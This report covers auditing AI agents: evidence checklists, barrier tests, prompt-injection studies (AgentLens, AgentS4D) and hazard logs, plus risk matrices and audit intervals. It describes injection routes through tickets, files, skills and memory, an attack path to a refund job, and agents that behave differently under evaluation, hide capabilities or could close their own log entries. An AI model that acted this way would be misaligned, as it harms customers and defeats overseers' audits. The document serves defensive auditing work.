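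| Data | Where could the most sensitive data go? | A map from the data to every exit, and the results of a decoy test | "It only sees customer data" |
| Data | Can text from outsiders cause a sensitive action? | Tests with harmless planted instructions in each kind of material the agent reads | Somebody tested the chat window but not tickets, files or memory |
| Network | Which addresses can the agent's computer reach? | Connection attempts from inside, matched with the firewall's log | A network diagram |
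| Outside tools | Is the version in use the one somebody reviewed? | Running versions, compared with the approved list | The configuration fetches the latest version |
| Outside tools | What happens when a supplier adds an action? | A record of the last such change, showing that the action stayed blocked until review | Nobody knows when the tool last changed |
| Other agents | Does the agent verify what other agents tell it? | A false "refund approved" note in a test system, which the billing agent rejects | The billing agent pays |
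| Other agents | What limits retries, repeated calls and new agents? | A test task that stops at the limit | The only limit is the monthly bill |
| Human approval | Which actions wait for a person, and who chose them? | A sample of completed actions, each matched with an approval that the agent didn't record itself | The agent decides when to ask |
| Human approval | Do the approvers notice a bad request? | Results from planted bad requests, and the number of requests per person per day | Three hundred approvals a day and no refusals |
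| Logs | Can someone reconstruct an action from records the agent can't alter? | One action, chosen at random, traced from request to effect | The agent writes the only log |
| Recovery | How long does it take to stop the agent and end its access? | A timed drill | A telephone number nobody has tried |
| Recovery | Can the shop restore what the agent could destroy? | A timed restoration, with the records counted and compared | "The backup runs every night" |

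Several rows depend on evidence from a source other than the agent or its owner. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) suggests checking an inventory against the identity provider, the store of secret keys and the configuration of the gateway (the component that the agent's requests pass through). It also suggests establishing, for every record behind an audit opinion, what population the record covers, what was left out and why. For example, if the shop supplies fifty approvals, the auditors should ask how many sensitive actions occurred in the same period. If there were sixty, ten went ahead without approval or without a record of it.

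*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends asking anyone who advertises "tamper-proof" logs which record the agent does not write. An agent's account of an email it sent might be wrong or incomplete, but the mail server keeps a separate record, and comparing the two can expose errors in either. According to OpenAI, the combined records should show at least who started the task, which agent acted, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals or refusals, and what changed as a result. Sensitive content can stay out of the log as long as investigators can still connect the entries.

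### Routine tests of barriers

The shop can run four of these tests without specialists, provided that it warns whoever is on call and uses invented data.

For the decoy test, the auditors create a fictional customer with an unusual name and an email address that the shop controls. No real ticket should lead the agent to her record. The auditors then run tasks that might expose her details, including a test ticket from another "customer" that asks for them. Afterwards they search outgoing mail, reports, logs and the agent's memory for her name, and check whether anybody received an alert when the agent opened the record. A leak or a missed alert is a failure on its own. The search will miss disclosures that don't name her, such as "a customer in Ghent has moved house". If the auditors also plant a decoy password, it should open nothing, so that leaking it does no harm.

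To test the network, an engineer works inside the agent's sandbox, using the agent's own account. She first connects to an address that the agent is supposed to reach, to show that the connection works. She then tries an outside address that the auditors control, the billing system and any other internal system that the agent doesn't need. These later attempts should all fail and appear in the firewall's log. If an attempt fails without a log entry, the firewall may have blocked it, but nobody would learn that an agent had been trying to get through. Environments built for testing need the same check. The containers that *AgentS4D* used kept access to the public internet, although no task targeted it.

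A successful backup job shows only that the software copied something. To test recovery, the shop restores the latest copy onto a separate machine, counts the orders and compares a sample with the originals. It records how long the recovery takes and how old the copy is. If the backup runs at two in the morning and the agent deletes the orders at five in the afternoon, the shop loses fifteen hours of orders even if the restoration works. Somebody should also try to delete a test backup with the agent's account.

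The last test measures how long an agent keeps its access after the shop has cancelled it. The auditors give the agent a harmless repeating task, such as reading a test record every five seconds, and the administrator then cancels the agent's key. If the last successful read comes almost fifteen minutes later, some system was still accepting a token it had issued earlier. *How Agents Ask for Permission* tested revocation in a similar way, by repeating the task to see whether it failed and checking whether the menus showed the change. The auditors should also look for work that the agent had already handed to a queue or to another agent.

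The time matters because it sets an upper limit on the damage:

*harm before the agent stops = rate × (time to notice + time to reach someone + access that remains)*

Suppose the deletion tool allows twenty records a minute. If the shop needs thirty minutes to notice the deletions, ten to reach the administrator and fifteen for the last token to expire, the agent could delete 20 × 55 = 1,100 records. Lowering the limit to two a minute would cut that to 110, and may be easier than making everybody respond faster.

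One refusal is strong evidence that a fixed rule, such as a database permission, works, because the rule should give the same result each time. A barrier that involves judgement may not, so one refusal is weak evidence that it works. If a reviewing model catches all of 20 planted bad commands, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To support a claim that it misses fewer than one in 100, the auditors would need about 300 trials without a miss, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The result would apply only to commands like the ones they planted. A person who approves requests can't sit through 300 drills, so the organization will know less about how reliable that barrier is and should depend on it less.

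### AgentLens: from suspected weakness to working test

Auditors who have an agent's source code can automate part of this work. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for weaknesses in the code and configuration before deployment, then runs the agent to find out which ones matter.

The system first draws a graph of the agent's components and how data and commands pass between them. It marks safeguards and possible weaknesses on the graph, taking the weaknesses from public databases and a scan based on OWASP's ten entries. Next it searches for paths by which text from outsiders could reach a sensitive operation, such as running code or reading a file. A language model then writes a test for each path, spread over several turns of an ordinary-looking task, and the system checks whether running the test breaks a security rule. Security experts reviewed the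 findings.

Lv and colleagues tried it on five widely used coding agents. The first stage marked 535 components as possibly weak. These led to 70 distinct paths, 44 of which (63%) produced a confirmed vulnerability. Goose, the agent with the most marked components (303), had only 12 paths, so counting warnings would have been a poor way to locate the danger. Auditing each agent took about 40 minutes. Twelve of the vulnerabilities have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

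One of the twelve shows why a safeguard needs testing. The coding agent Aider asks its user to confirm before it fetches a web address. An auditor relying on a stated or configured answer would record this as human approval. But neither the confirmation step nor the tool checked whether the address belonged to an internal system, so a user who accepted a plausible request could send the agent to one it should never reach.

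The system found 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow, a program for building agents. AgentFuzz, which tests running agents with single prompts, found three. Agent Audit, which only reads code and configuration, raised only false alarms, some of them about dummy keys in test files. Lv and colleagues also tested their system on 20 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. It found 15 and raised no false alarms, while the underlying model alone found at most two.

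So it missed a quarter of a small set of known flaws, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the five main agents have in total, so the 44 don't give a detection rate. All five agents write software, and agents that answer customers may fail differently. The method also needs source code, which many suppliers won't provide. And because it examines the agent as its developers built it, it could miss the shop's path to refunds, just as Agent-BOM could.

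### AgentS4D: the same hazard by different routes

*AgentS4D*, the benchmark cited earlier for harm that final outputs don't show, tests complete agents on office tasks. The researchers made 328 cases from 76 tasks, each of which had a set of files and a required result, by adding one piece of harmful material per case. The agent received this material through one of six routes: the user's message, a file, a web page, an installed skill, the agent's memory or an outside tool. The cases covered nine kinds of harm, including data leaks, destructive actions and unauthorised access. The researchers invented or controlled all passwords and targets.

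Every case ran on 20 configurations, combining five models with four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions). What counted as unsafe was specified before each run and included some prohibited attempts that did no damage. Of 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68.0%) were unsafe. Nearly all of the unsafe runs, 4,344 (66.2% of the total), also finished the job. A manager who checked only whether the job was finished would have accepted 94% of all runs, including those 4,344.

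The share of unsafe runs depended on both the model and the harness. Among conclusive runs with some sign that the agent encountered the harmful material, it ranged from 58% to 94% across configurations. Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest share under every harness, but no single harness had the lowest share for every model. A model's test result may therefore not hold when a supplier puts the model inside different software.

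The comparison between routes is the most useful result for the checklist, but also the least certain. When the harmful instruction was hidden inside otherwise normal content, the unsafe share was 99% through installed skills and 47% through outside tools. The two sets contained different cases, however, so the tasks may explain part of the gap. The researchers also compared 32 groups of cases that shared a task, a tactic and an intended harm but used different routes, and found an average difference of 41 percentage points. Chance alone could produce a difference that large. The groups contained only 66 cases in total, so nearly every group was a pair, and each configuration ran each case once. If every run had a 68% chance of being unsafe whatever the route, two runs would still disagree 2 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 44% of the time. Separating the effect of the route from chance would require repeated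 runs. Until then, testing every route by which text can enter is a sensible precaution, since a pass through one route is weak evidence about the others.

Every case behind the 68% contained an attack, so the figure doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary offices. The rate could be higher in a worst case, because the simulated attacker prepared one fixed text and couldn't adapt it to what the agent did. The researchers added no defences of their own, so a company with good barriers might see the same attempts and much less harm.

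### Objections to checklists

People filling in a checklist learn which answers avoid further questions, so a form full of "yes" can make a dangerous system look properly examined. Automating the checklist doesn't remove the problem. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* tested a set of five rules, based on OWASP guidance, for spotting agents with excessive permissions. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the rules scored between 0.41 and 0.96 depending on where the test data came from. They scored 0.06 to 0.26 higher than a rule that flags every agent on four sources, and slightly lower on two others.

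Requiring evidence makes it harder to tick a box without doing the test, because a team has to hold a timed drill to produce its log. But a developer can still run the drill on the one agent he knows will pass. The auditors should therefore choose the agent, action or backup themselves, and repeat a few of the tests the team says it has already done. This takes time, so a small team might do better to test the answers to six questions than to answer a longer checklist without testing. It would be reasonable to keep the questions on excess permissions, text from outsiders, network access, revocation, backups and approval for irreversible actions.

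A second complaint is that a checklist contains only known hazards. The refund job would not have appeared on any published list. The team should therefore look for hazards itself before it opens the checklist, as with a language model's list, and add what it finds as new questions. Some items also protect against hazards nobody has imagined. A limit of twenty deletions a minute applies whether the deletions come from a prompt injection, a misread complaint or a fault in the billing software, and a tested backup helps after any of them. That is a reason to give limits and recovery more weight than OWASP's headings or Google's questions do.

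The hardest objection is that a good result could mean only that the agent behaves well in tests. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents based on language models may change their behaviour during evaluation, and that some have given false information or hidden what they can do.

Much of the checklist avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on the agent's choices. An engineer can try the forbidden connection and the deletion herself, using the agent's account and no model. If the database blocks her, it should block the agent too. The objection applies fully to questions about conduct, such as whether planted text can influence the agent. Failing such a test is informative, but passing it gives only limited reassurance. The agencies recommend varying the conditions and timing of evaluations and comparing an agent's stated intentions with its observed behaviour, so records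 of ordinary work have to supplement the tests. Neither the tests nor the records show how an agent would act in a situation that has never come up. Where a wrong action could do serious harm, the shop needs at least one barrier that would hold even if the test results were misleading.

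## How are blind spots and mitigations recorded from one audit to the next?

Test results go out of date, so next year's auditors need a hazard log to find out what was tested, how, and what has changed since. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) describes how military projects keep one. The log covers conceivable accidents as well as past ones, and records what people decided, when and why. The ministry wrote this procedure for military equipment, so using it for AI agents means adapting it.

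### What an entry contains

Each hazard gets an identifier that never changes, so that two teams can't count the same hazard twice under different names. The entry describes the hazard as a condition that somebody can change, such as "the report runner can save files in the folder that starts refunds". That shows a developer where to look, whereas "refund fraud" names only an outcome. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that vague entries are hard to reorganise later, because every change has to be recorded.

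The path to harm lists the steps from the condition to the damage, and the evidence field records what the auditors saw when they tried it. The next fields are for ratings, and the record needs more than one. HSE's *Risk Assessment Form* (2023), used by Ireland's health service, has space for the rating before existing controls, the rating with them, and the rating staff hope to reach after further action. With only one rating, a reader could mistake a planned improvement for one already made. According to slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, the American military standard for system safety keeps the first rating as a fixed baseline.

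The owner is the person who has to put a mitigation in place. The UK Ministry of Defence assigns owners to individual controls rather than to hazards, because one hazard often needs several controls that different people look after. The entry also includes a due date, the date of the last test and a status.

This invented entry follows the shop's refund path through three audits. The ratings run from 1 (lowest) to 5.

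| Field | First audit, March | Second audit, September | Third audit, the following March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | H-07 | H-07 | H-07 |
| Hazard | The report runner can save files in the folder that starts refunds | Same | Same, through a different folder |
| Path to harm | Stranger's ticket, agent, report runner, refund folder, refund job, customers' cards | Blocked at the refund folder | Open again, through the reports folder |
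| Evidence | A test file made the job pay one cent to a test card | The storage system refused the test file | The test file paid one cent again |
| Rating before mitigation | Likelihood 3, severity 4 | Likelihood 3, severity 4 | Likelihood 3, severity 4 |
| Rating with the mitigations in place | Likelihood 3, severity 4 | Likelihood 1, severity 4 | Likelihood 3, severity 4, until finance switched the job off |
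| Mitigation | Planned: an account that can write only to a separate reports folder | In place since 22 April | Planned: remove the job and have staff enter refunds in the billing system |
| Owner | Developer of the report runner | Developer of the report runner | Head of finance |
| Due date | 30 April | None outstanding | 15 April |
| Last tested | 12 March | 9 September | 11 March |
| Status | Open | Closed on 24 April | Reopened |

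The developer reported that the new account was ready on 22 April, but the entry stayed open for two more days, until a colleague tried to save a file in the refund folder and failed. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise recommends keeping a hazard open until somebody confirms that every mitigation is complete.

In January the shop moved to a new storage supplier. An engineer copied both folders into one and pointed the refund job at it. Nobody changed the agent, and its account still had exactly the permission listed in the log, to write to the reports folder. Auditors who checked only that setting would have missed the problem. The third team found it because they repeated the test recorded in the log.

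### Recording what the auditors did not see

The UK Ministry of Defence suggests that a hazard log have sections for accidents, hazards, the overall risk and a journal of changes, but it suggests none for what the analysts did not examine. The log for an agent's environment needs such a section, so that nobody takes a missing entry to mean that the analysts checked and found no hazard.

Blind spots fall into four kinds, each with a different remedy. This division is a practical suggestion and doesn't come from a published standard.

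| Kind of blind spot | Example at the shop | Owner | Expires | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of scope | The warehouse's stock-ordering agent, because the team ran out of time | Head of operations | 30 June | An audit of that agent |
| No access | Which of the ticket supplier's staff can edit tickets | Purchasing manager | 1 September, when the contract ends | A list from the supplier, or a right to inspect in the next contract |
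| No log | What the report runner does on its supplier's servers | Developer of the report runner | 31 May | A record of each action from the supplier |
| Untested assumption | The support agent carries nothing over from one ticket to the next | Developer of the agent | 15 April | Two test tickets, the second asking about the first |

People easily overlook behaviour that leaves no log, because the records they do have look complete. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents may start secondary tasks or pass work along a chain of other agents in ways that operators can't always see. An auditor can look for gaps by giving an agent a known task and checking whether every step appears in the records.

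Mitigations often depend on untested assumptions that are easy to miss. The shop's fix for the email leak depends on the assumption in the table, so the log should link that blind spot to the email hazard. If nobody has tested the assumption by 15 April, the hazard's current rating should return to its level before the mitigation.

An expired blind spot stays in the log as overdue until its owner examines the missing part or renews the entry with a reason and a new date. Renewal can become a habit, so the log should also show how many times each entry has been renewed. When a blind spot belongs to another team, the auditors should tell that team about it. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a project to pass hazards that belong to someone else to the person responsible and record that it did.

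### Ranking the mitigations

Two mitigations can lower a rating by the same amount on paper but differ greatly in how long they last. For a ranking of mitigations, we can look to occupational safety, where *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency CDC, sorts measures into five levels and recommends starting at the top. It doesn't mention AI agents, so the second and third columns below adapt it to them.

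| Workplace level | Equivalent for an agent | Applied to the shop's tool for erasing customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Remove the tool | Staff erase the records themselves |
| Substitution | Provide a narrower tool | The agent can only file a request, which a simple program checks and carries out |
| Engineering controls | Enforce a technical limit | The tool accepts one customer at a time and refuses while a refund is open |
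| Administrative controls | Require a procedure | An employee approves each erasure |
| Personal protective equipment | Warn people | A notice tells staff that the agent may confuse customers with the same name |

According to the CDC, the top three levels work better because they require little effort from people once they are in place. Procedures and protective equipment take continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Likewise, at the shop, a limit inside the tool works however busy the day is, but an employee's attention varies.

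A mitigation's rank depends on what it relies on. Software can reliably hold an erasure until somebody clicks "approve", which is a technical limit, but whether that person notices the wrong Maria Keller is a matter of procedure. An instruction telling the model to be careful belongs near the bottom, with the warnings. Such instructions did little in the experiments by Qiao and colleagues.

A substitute can bring its own hazards, which the CDC advises comparing with the original ones. For example, the program that carries out erasures might run every request twice after a restart. The agency also says that the best engineering controls are ones users can't modify. For an agent, that means its account must not be able to change the limit.

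Removing or replacing a tool is usually easiest while developers are still designing the agent. Later, other work may depend on the tool, and the shop may need a procedure to follow until it can be removed or replaced. The log should mark that procedure as temporary, because otherwise the procedure will probably become permanent.

The translation fits least well at the bottom of the hierarchy. Gloves protect a worker after other controls have failed, whereas a warning relies on people being careful. A tested backup is closer to gloves because it reduces the harm after a wrong deletion, and it is far more dependable than a warning. The hierarchy ranks ways to prevent exposure and barely covers recovery, so it isn't a good reason for the shop to give backups a low priority.

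### How a risk matrix can put hazards in the wrong order

Teams usually enter the ranks in H-07 into a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or a word such as "medium", and teams work on the worst cells first. Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that this can put a smaller risk ahead of a larger one.

Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1 and the matrix divides each into "low" and "high" at 0.5. One hazard has a likelihood of 0.51 and a severity of 0.51, so it counts as high on both and goes to the top. Another has a likelihood of 0.49 and a severity of 0.99. It counts as low on one scale and ranks below the first. But multiplying likelihood by severity gives

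0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26

0.49 × 0.99 ≈ 0.49

so the hazard in second place carries almost twice the risk.

Adding cells to a risk matrix makes each step smaller, but the matrix can still rank two hazards on either side of a boundary in the wrong order. Hazards in the same cell can also look equal when they aren't. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* explains that when each band is ten times the one before, risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100.

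*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated with a US military matrix. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the first as medium and the second as high, although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. For the same reason, an agent's disclosure of one customer's address every few hours could seem less urgent than a rare, large data leak.

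The errors become systematic when severe hazards are rare and mild ones common. Suppose that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, and the matrix still cuts at 0.5. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 rates as medium because it is high on one scale, but its product is only 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales rates as low, with a product of 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example has a product below 0.125 and every low one has a product of at least 0.125, so a coin toss would order them better than the matrix does. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that we should expect this pattern, because people work hardest to prevent the worst events. Hazards in agents' environments may well follow it too, if the agents' owners put the strongest barriers around the most damaging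 actions.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues placed twelve infections from blood transfusions in a matrix, using Canadian data in which severity and frequency were negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix correctly separated medium risks from low ones, though risks within the low category differed a thousandfold. Wrong rankings appeared only after they added hypothetical hazards that fitted the pattern in the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. However, none of the real infections rated as high risk, so the data couldn't test the high-risk part of the matrix, which matters most.

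Defenders value the matrix mainly for the discussion it starts, which Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also argues that the matrix gives some consistency in setting priorities. But a matrix may not be the clearest way to present the result. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants, in which matrices were not always better than plain text.

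Krisper would have the team replace matrices with two estimated ranges, one for how often something happens and one for how much it costs. A computer then draws thousands of combinations from these ranges to calculate how likely the total loss is to exceed a given amount. This keeps the uncertainty visible. The shop's ranges would be wide and partly guesswork, since it has no history of strangers attacking its refund job. But writing "between once in twenty years and twice a year" is still better than writing "3", because next year's team can see what its predecessors believed and correct it.

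The shop could make an easier improvement by following the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to rate reversibility alongside impact and likelihood. It could first review every hazard that could cause serious and irreversible harm, however unlikely. If the hazard rated 0.49 and 0.99 involved publishing medical details, the shop would then review it before consulting the matrix. The test has to include severity because some irreversible mistakes, such as sending an email with a spelling error, do little harm.

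### Accepting a risk for a limited time

The auditors found H-07 on 12 March, and the developer had until 30 April to fix it. During those seven weeks, the agent had to either stop or run with a known hazard. US defence policy has covered this situation since 2007. According to NDIA, it requires someone to accept the risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to a known hazard. An organization that discovers a hazard in a running agent is already exposed, so it should decide the same day whether to accept the risk or stop the agent.

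The log should record who accepted the risk, the rating at the time, the reason, any conditions and the date the acceptance ends. For H-07, the head of finance might accept the risk until 30 April on condition that a clerk checks the day's refunds every evening. If the new account isn't ready by then, the acceptance lapses and she has to switch off the refund job or decide again.

The person who benefits from the agent shouldn't decide alone whether to accept a risk of harm to somebody else. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* quotes the US military standard, which requires a representative of the users to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The shop could ask its data protection officer to speak for customers whose addresses might leak.

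The standard also requires a new acceptance when accident reports or experience show that a risk has changed. That rule depends on somebody noticing the change, and suppliers can suddenly alter an agent's tools without producing a report. A fixed expiry date is therefore a sensible addition. A change of model, tool or account should end the acceptance early.

### Comparing two logs

People should update the log whenever they find a hazard, have an incident or change the system, so to compare two audits, the team needs a dated copy of the log from each. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this copy a hazard log report. The ministry forbids deleting entries from the log. A hazard that no longer applies stays in the log, marked as closed, with the reason.

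The total number of open hazards doesn't show how many were closed or found between audits. If the shop had 20 open hazards in March and 14 in September, it may have closed six and found none, or closed eleven and found five. Auditors can tell which happened by matching the hazards' identifiers. The total also depends on how long they waited between audits and how hard they looked.

Reopened hazards deserve attention first because they show that a mitigation didn't last. The team should find out why and then look for other mitigations with the same weakness. H-07 reopened because two folders were merged, so any other mitigation that relies on separate folders needs retesting.

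An overdue entry is a recorded warning that nobody has acted on. If its owner keeps moving the deadline, the entry no longer shows as overdue, so the log should keep the original due date next to the current one. An entry can also be overlooked when its owner has left the company, because nobody reads the reminders.

Accepted risks can look settled for years, so the team should compare the date of each acceptance with the changes recorded in the log. If the head of customer service accepted a risk in March and the supplier replaced the model in June, her acceptance applied to the earlier agent. The auditors should ask her again even if the acceptance hasn't expired.

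Ratings need more care because, as Cox notes, different people can give opposite ratings to the same risk. A fall from 4 to 2 may only mean that the second audit team was more optimistic. A team that lowers a rating should cite a mitigation or new evidence. Otherwise, the old rating should stand.

### Verifying that a hazard is closed

NDIA's list of the minimum contents of a US military hazard record includes how someone verified that the risk had fallen. The simplest way to verify this is to repeat the test that exposed the hazard and confirm that it no longer succeeds. Someone other than the mitigation's owner should run the test, since the developer who built the new account will tend to try the cases he had in mind when he built it.

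Closing H-07 requires more than one refused file. The tester should also save an ordinary report to confirm that the tool still works, because staff may quietly undo a fix that stops them from doing their jobs. The auditors should then search the map again for another way to reach the refund job.

A team may close a hazard without fixing it because the tool has been removed or because the team decided that the attack path isn't credible. The entry should state the reason, since a path that nobody found credible in March may seem credible once an attacker has published it. In the UK, a safety officer has to approve each new version of the *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers health software. A small company could similarly have one named person sign every closure.

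### Who may read the log

The log lists working routes into the shop's systems, untested barriers, and places where nobody is looking, so it would be very useful to a thief. But people can't fix hazards they don't know about, and the UK Ministry of Defence wants everyone who genuinely needs access to have it. It lets one administrator edit the log, gives everyone else read-only access, and requires secure storage and backups.

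The shop can reduce the conflict by splitting each entry. Most staff see the hazard, its owner and the due date, while the exact test steps go into a separate file for the people who do the repairs and testing. The shop should never store passwords or real customer data in either place.

The agents must not have access to the hazard log either. If the support agent can search the company's shared documents, a stranger might use a ticket to get it to summarise the log. An agent with write access could close the entries that concern it. The auditors should add the log to their map and try to open it from every agent's account.

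The UK Ministry of Defence also warns that the log could be used in legal proceedings, and says that entries must therefore be accurate, complete and attributable. A manager worried about this may instead ask the auditors to leave out the worst findings. That would hide the hazards from the people who have to fix them, and the refund job, for example, would keep paying whatever its file listed.

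## How often should the audit be repeated, and by whom?

An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on information from the procurement agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access, which lets him change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs show a trusted agent doing its job, so the organisation is slow to notice.

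The Australian Signals Directorate uses this hypothetical case to illustrate excessive privileges, but it also shows how an audit goes out of date. A careful audit at launch would have found the procurement agent's broad access, which was a hazard from the first day. Other agents began to rely on the procurement agent later, so an attack that could at first have disrupted purchasing could now affect all of them too. A reviewer who compared the procurement agent's permissions with the approved list would have missed this change, because the permissions had stayed the same.

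### Fixed dates, changes and continuous checks

An organisation can repeat an audit on fixed dates, repeat part of it whenever something changes, or have software check continuously.

Audits on fixed dates happen whether or not anyone notices a change. An audit every March could detect the other agents' growing reliance, even though no single event caused it. But a hazard that appears in April will remain for eleven months. Staff also know when the auditors are coming and can tidy up beforehand, so the auditors should make some checks unannounced.

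Reviewing a change before it takes effect can prevent a hazard, but only if somebody realises that the change matters. A rule that covered only changes to the agent would have missed the storage move that reopened the shop's path to refunds, so the shop needs to review changes to every system on the agent's map. An engineer about to merge two folders should be able to see that an agent writes to one of them.

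Software can compare the current settings with the last approved ones every night. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends logging changes to identities and privileges, auditing them regularly for drift, and setting rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A nightly comparison could have reported the refund job's new folder within a day, but only if someone had included the refund job. It would not have shown that a new file could start a payment.

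The agent's behaviour can also change while its settings stay the same. *AI Principles*, guidance from the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for card payments, recommends validating AI systems before and throughout their use. The same input can produce different outputs, and a system can drift as it takes in more material, some of which may come from attackers. The shop should therefore repeat its tests of the agent's conduct from time to time, even if the nightly comparison finds no differences.

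### What should trigger a new audit?

A change rarely requires repeating the whole audit. This table suggests where to start.

| Trigger | Why the last audit may no longer hold | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new action in an old one | It may complete a dangerous combination | The search of the map |
| A new model version | The agent may attempt things the old model refused | Tests of conduct, such as planted instructions |
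| A new data source | Outsiders may be able to write to it, or it may contain private data | Planted instructions and the decoy customer |
| A changed supplier | Accounts, folders and logs may work differently | Tests of every mitigation that depends on the supplier |
| More autonomy | Nobody may be checking for mistakes that an employee used to catch | Ratings of the hazards that relied on that employee |
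| New reliance on the agent | The agent's errors can spread further | Severity ratings, and the checks made by whoever receives its output |
| An incident or near miss | A barrier failed or nearly failed | The path involved, then other paths with the same barrier |

An increase in an agent's autonomy is easy to overlook because it may not involve new permissions. Suppose employees approve every refund above 50 euros, and the shop raises the limit to 200 because they are busy. The agent has the same tools and accounts as before, but it can now issue a refund four times as large without anyone looking at it.

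A new model version usually warrants a review, though it can also seem too minor for one because the shop may only have to change a name in a settings file. The US process safety rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, from its review of changes. A new valve of the same type could qualify, but a new model usually shouldn't, because the shop has no complete specification of the old model's behaviour to check it against. Wang and colleagues found that even models from one company can respond differently to the same dangerous request.

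Near misses matter because they reveal a weakness before it causes harm. The process safety rule in the eCFR requires employers to start investigating within 48 hours any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. The shop could use the same deadline if the agent tried to email a customer's details to a stranger and the email tool blocked the message. The shop should save the logs immediately, because some systems overwrite them.

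### Intervals in existing rules

The process safety rule and the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) each set several intervals. ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, its counterpart for AI, require internal audits at planned intervals but let each organisation choose them.

| Rule | Task | When |
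|---|---|---|
| US process safety rule | Update and revalidate the hazard analysis | At least every five years |
| US process safety rule | Audit compliance with the rule | At least every three years |
| US process safety rule | Certify that operating procedures are current | Every year |
| US process safety rule | Consider the safety effects of a change | Before the change |
| PCI DSS | Review user accounts, including suppliers' accounts | At least every six months |
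| PCI DSS | Review application and system accounts | At an interval based on the organisation's own risk analysis |
| PCI DSS | Remove or disable inactive user accounts | Within 90 days of inactivity |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Carry out internal audits | At planned intervals |

A five-year interval can suit a chemical plant because its tanks and pipes change slowly, and the employer has to review most changes before making them. The five-yearly analysis is meant to catch what those reviews missed. A plant that relied on the analysis alone would be breaking the rule.

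An agent's supplier can change a tool overnight, and many companies have no review that would catch this. Five years is also longer than most agents have existed. An organisation that adopted the five-year interval without the review of changes would be adopting the least protective part of the rule.

An extended plant shutdown does not delay or restart the five-year interval, as OSHA (2019) confirmed in a letter to an employer. The same rule makes sense for agents. If the shop switches its agent off for the summer, developers and suppliers will keep changing the systems around it, so the auditors should check those changes before anyone switches it back on.

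Under PCI DSS, how often an organisation must review an agent's access depends on whose account the agent uses. If the agent works through an employee's login, the organisation must review that account at least every six months. If the agent has its own system account, the organisation sets the interval and must justify it with a risk analysis. An organisation could therefore review an agent's account less often than the account of the person the agent replaced. A good risk analysis should prevent that by considering how much the agent can do and how quickly its tools change.

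The standard's guidance on user accounts suggests more frequent reviews, in which a direct manager could check the team's access each month and a senior manager the wider group's access each quarter. The council also advises updating security policies and procedures soon after a change instead of waiting for the next scheduled revision. The same advice would suit an agent's inventory.

### How many hazards are open at any time?

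A simple model can help an organisation choose how often to repeat the audit. Suppose new hazards arise at a steady rate of *r* a month and auditors come every *T* months. Each audit has a probability *p* of finding any particular hazard, regardless of what earlier audits found, and the organisation fixes every hazard as soon as somebody finds it.

A hazard can arise at any point between two audits, so on average it waits half an interval, or *T*/2, for the first one. If the auditors miss it, it waits another *T* months for the next audit, and so on. It takes 1/*p* audits on average to find a hazard, which means that auditors miss it 1/*p* − 1 times beforehand. The average time a hazard stays open is therefore

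*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

The average number of open hazards is the rate at which they arise multiplied by the average time they stay open:

*average open hazards = rT(1/p − 1/2)*

Suppose that four hazards arise each month and each audit finds 70% of those present. With quarterly audits, the average number of open hazards is 4 × 3 × (1/0.7 − 0.5), or about 11. Monthly audits reduce it to about 4. With quarterly audits that find 90%, the average is about 7.

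With an audit every five years, *T* is 60 and the average rises to about 223. At a plant where reviews of changes miss only one new hazard every two years, the same interval leaves about two open. These rates are invented, but they show why an interval can be judged only against how fast the environment changes.

More frequent audits don't help if each one becomes too superficial. If the shop replaces its quarterly audits with monthly ones that find only 30% of hazards, the average number of hazards present is still about 11. Monthly audits would be worthwhile only if they found more than 30%.

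Suppose that 60% of new hazards come from changes the shop makes itself, and that a review before each change catches 70% of those. The reviews would then prevent 42% of all new hazards, so *r* would fall from 4 to 2.32. Quarterly audits would leave about 6.5 hazards open, slightly fewer than the more thorough quarterly audits would leave without the reviews. This may be too optimistic, because the hazards that get past the review are probably harder to find, and later audits may also miss them.

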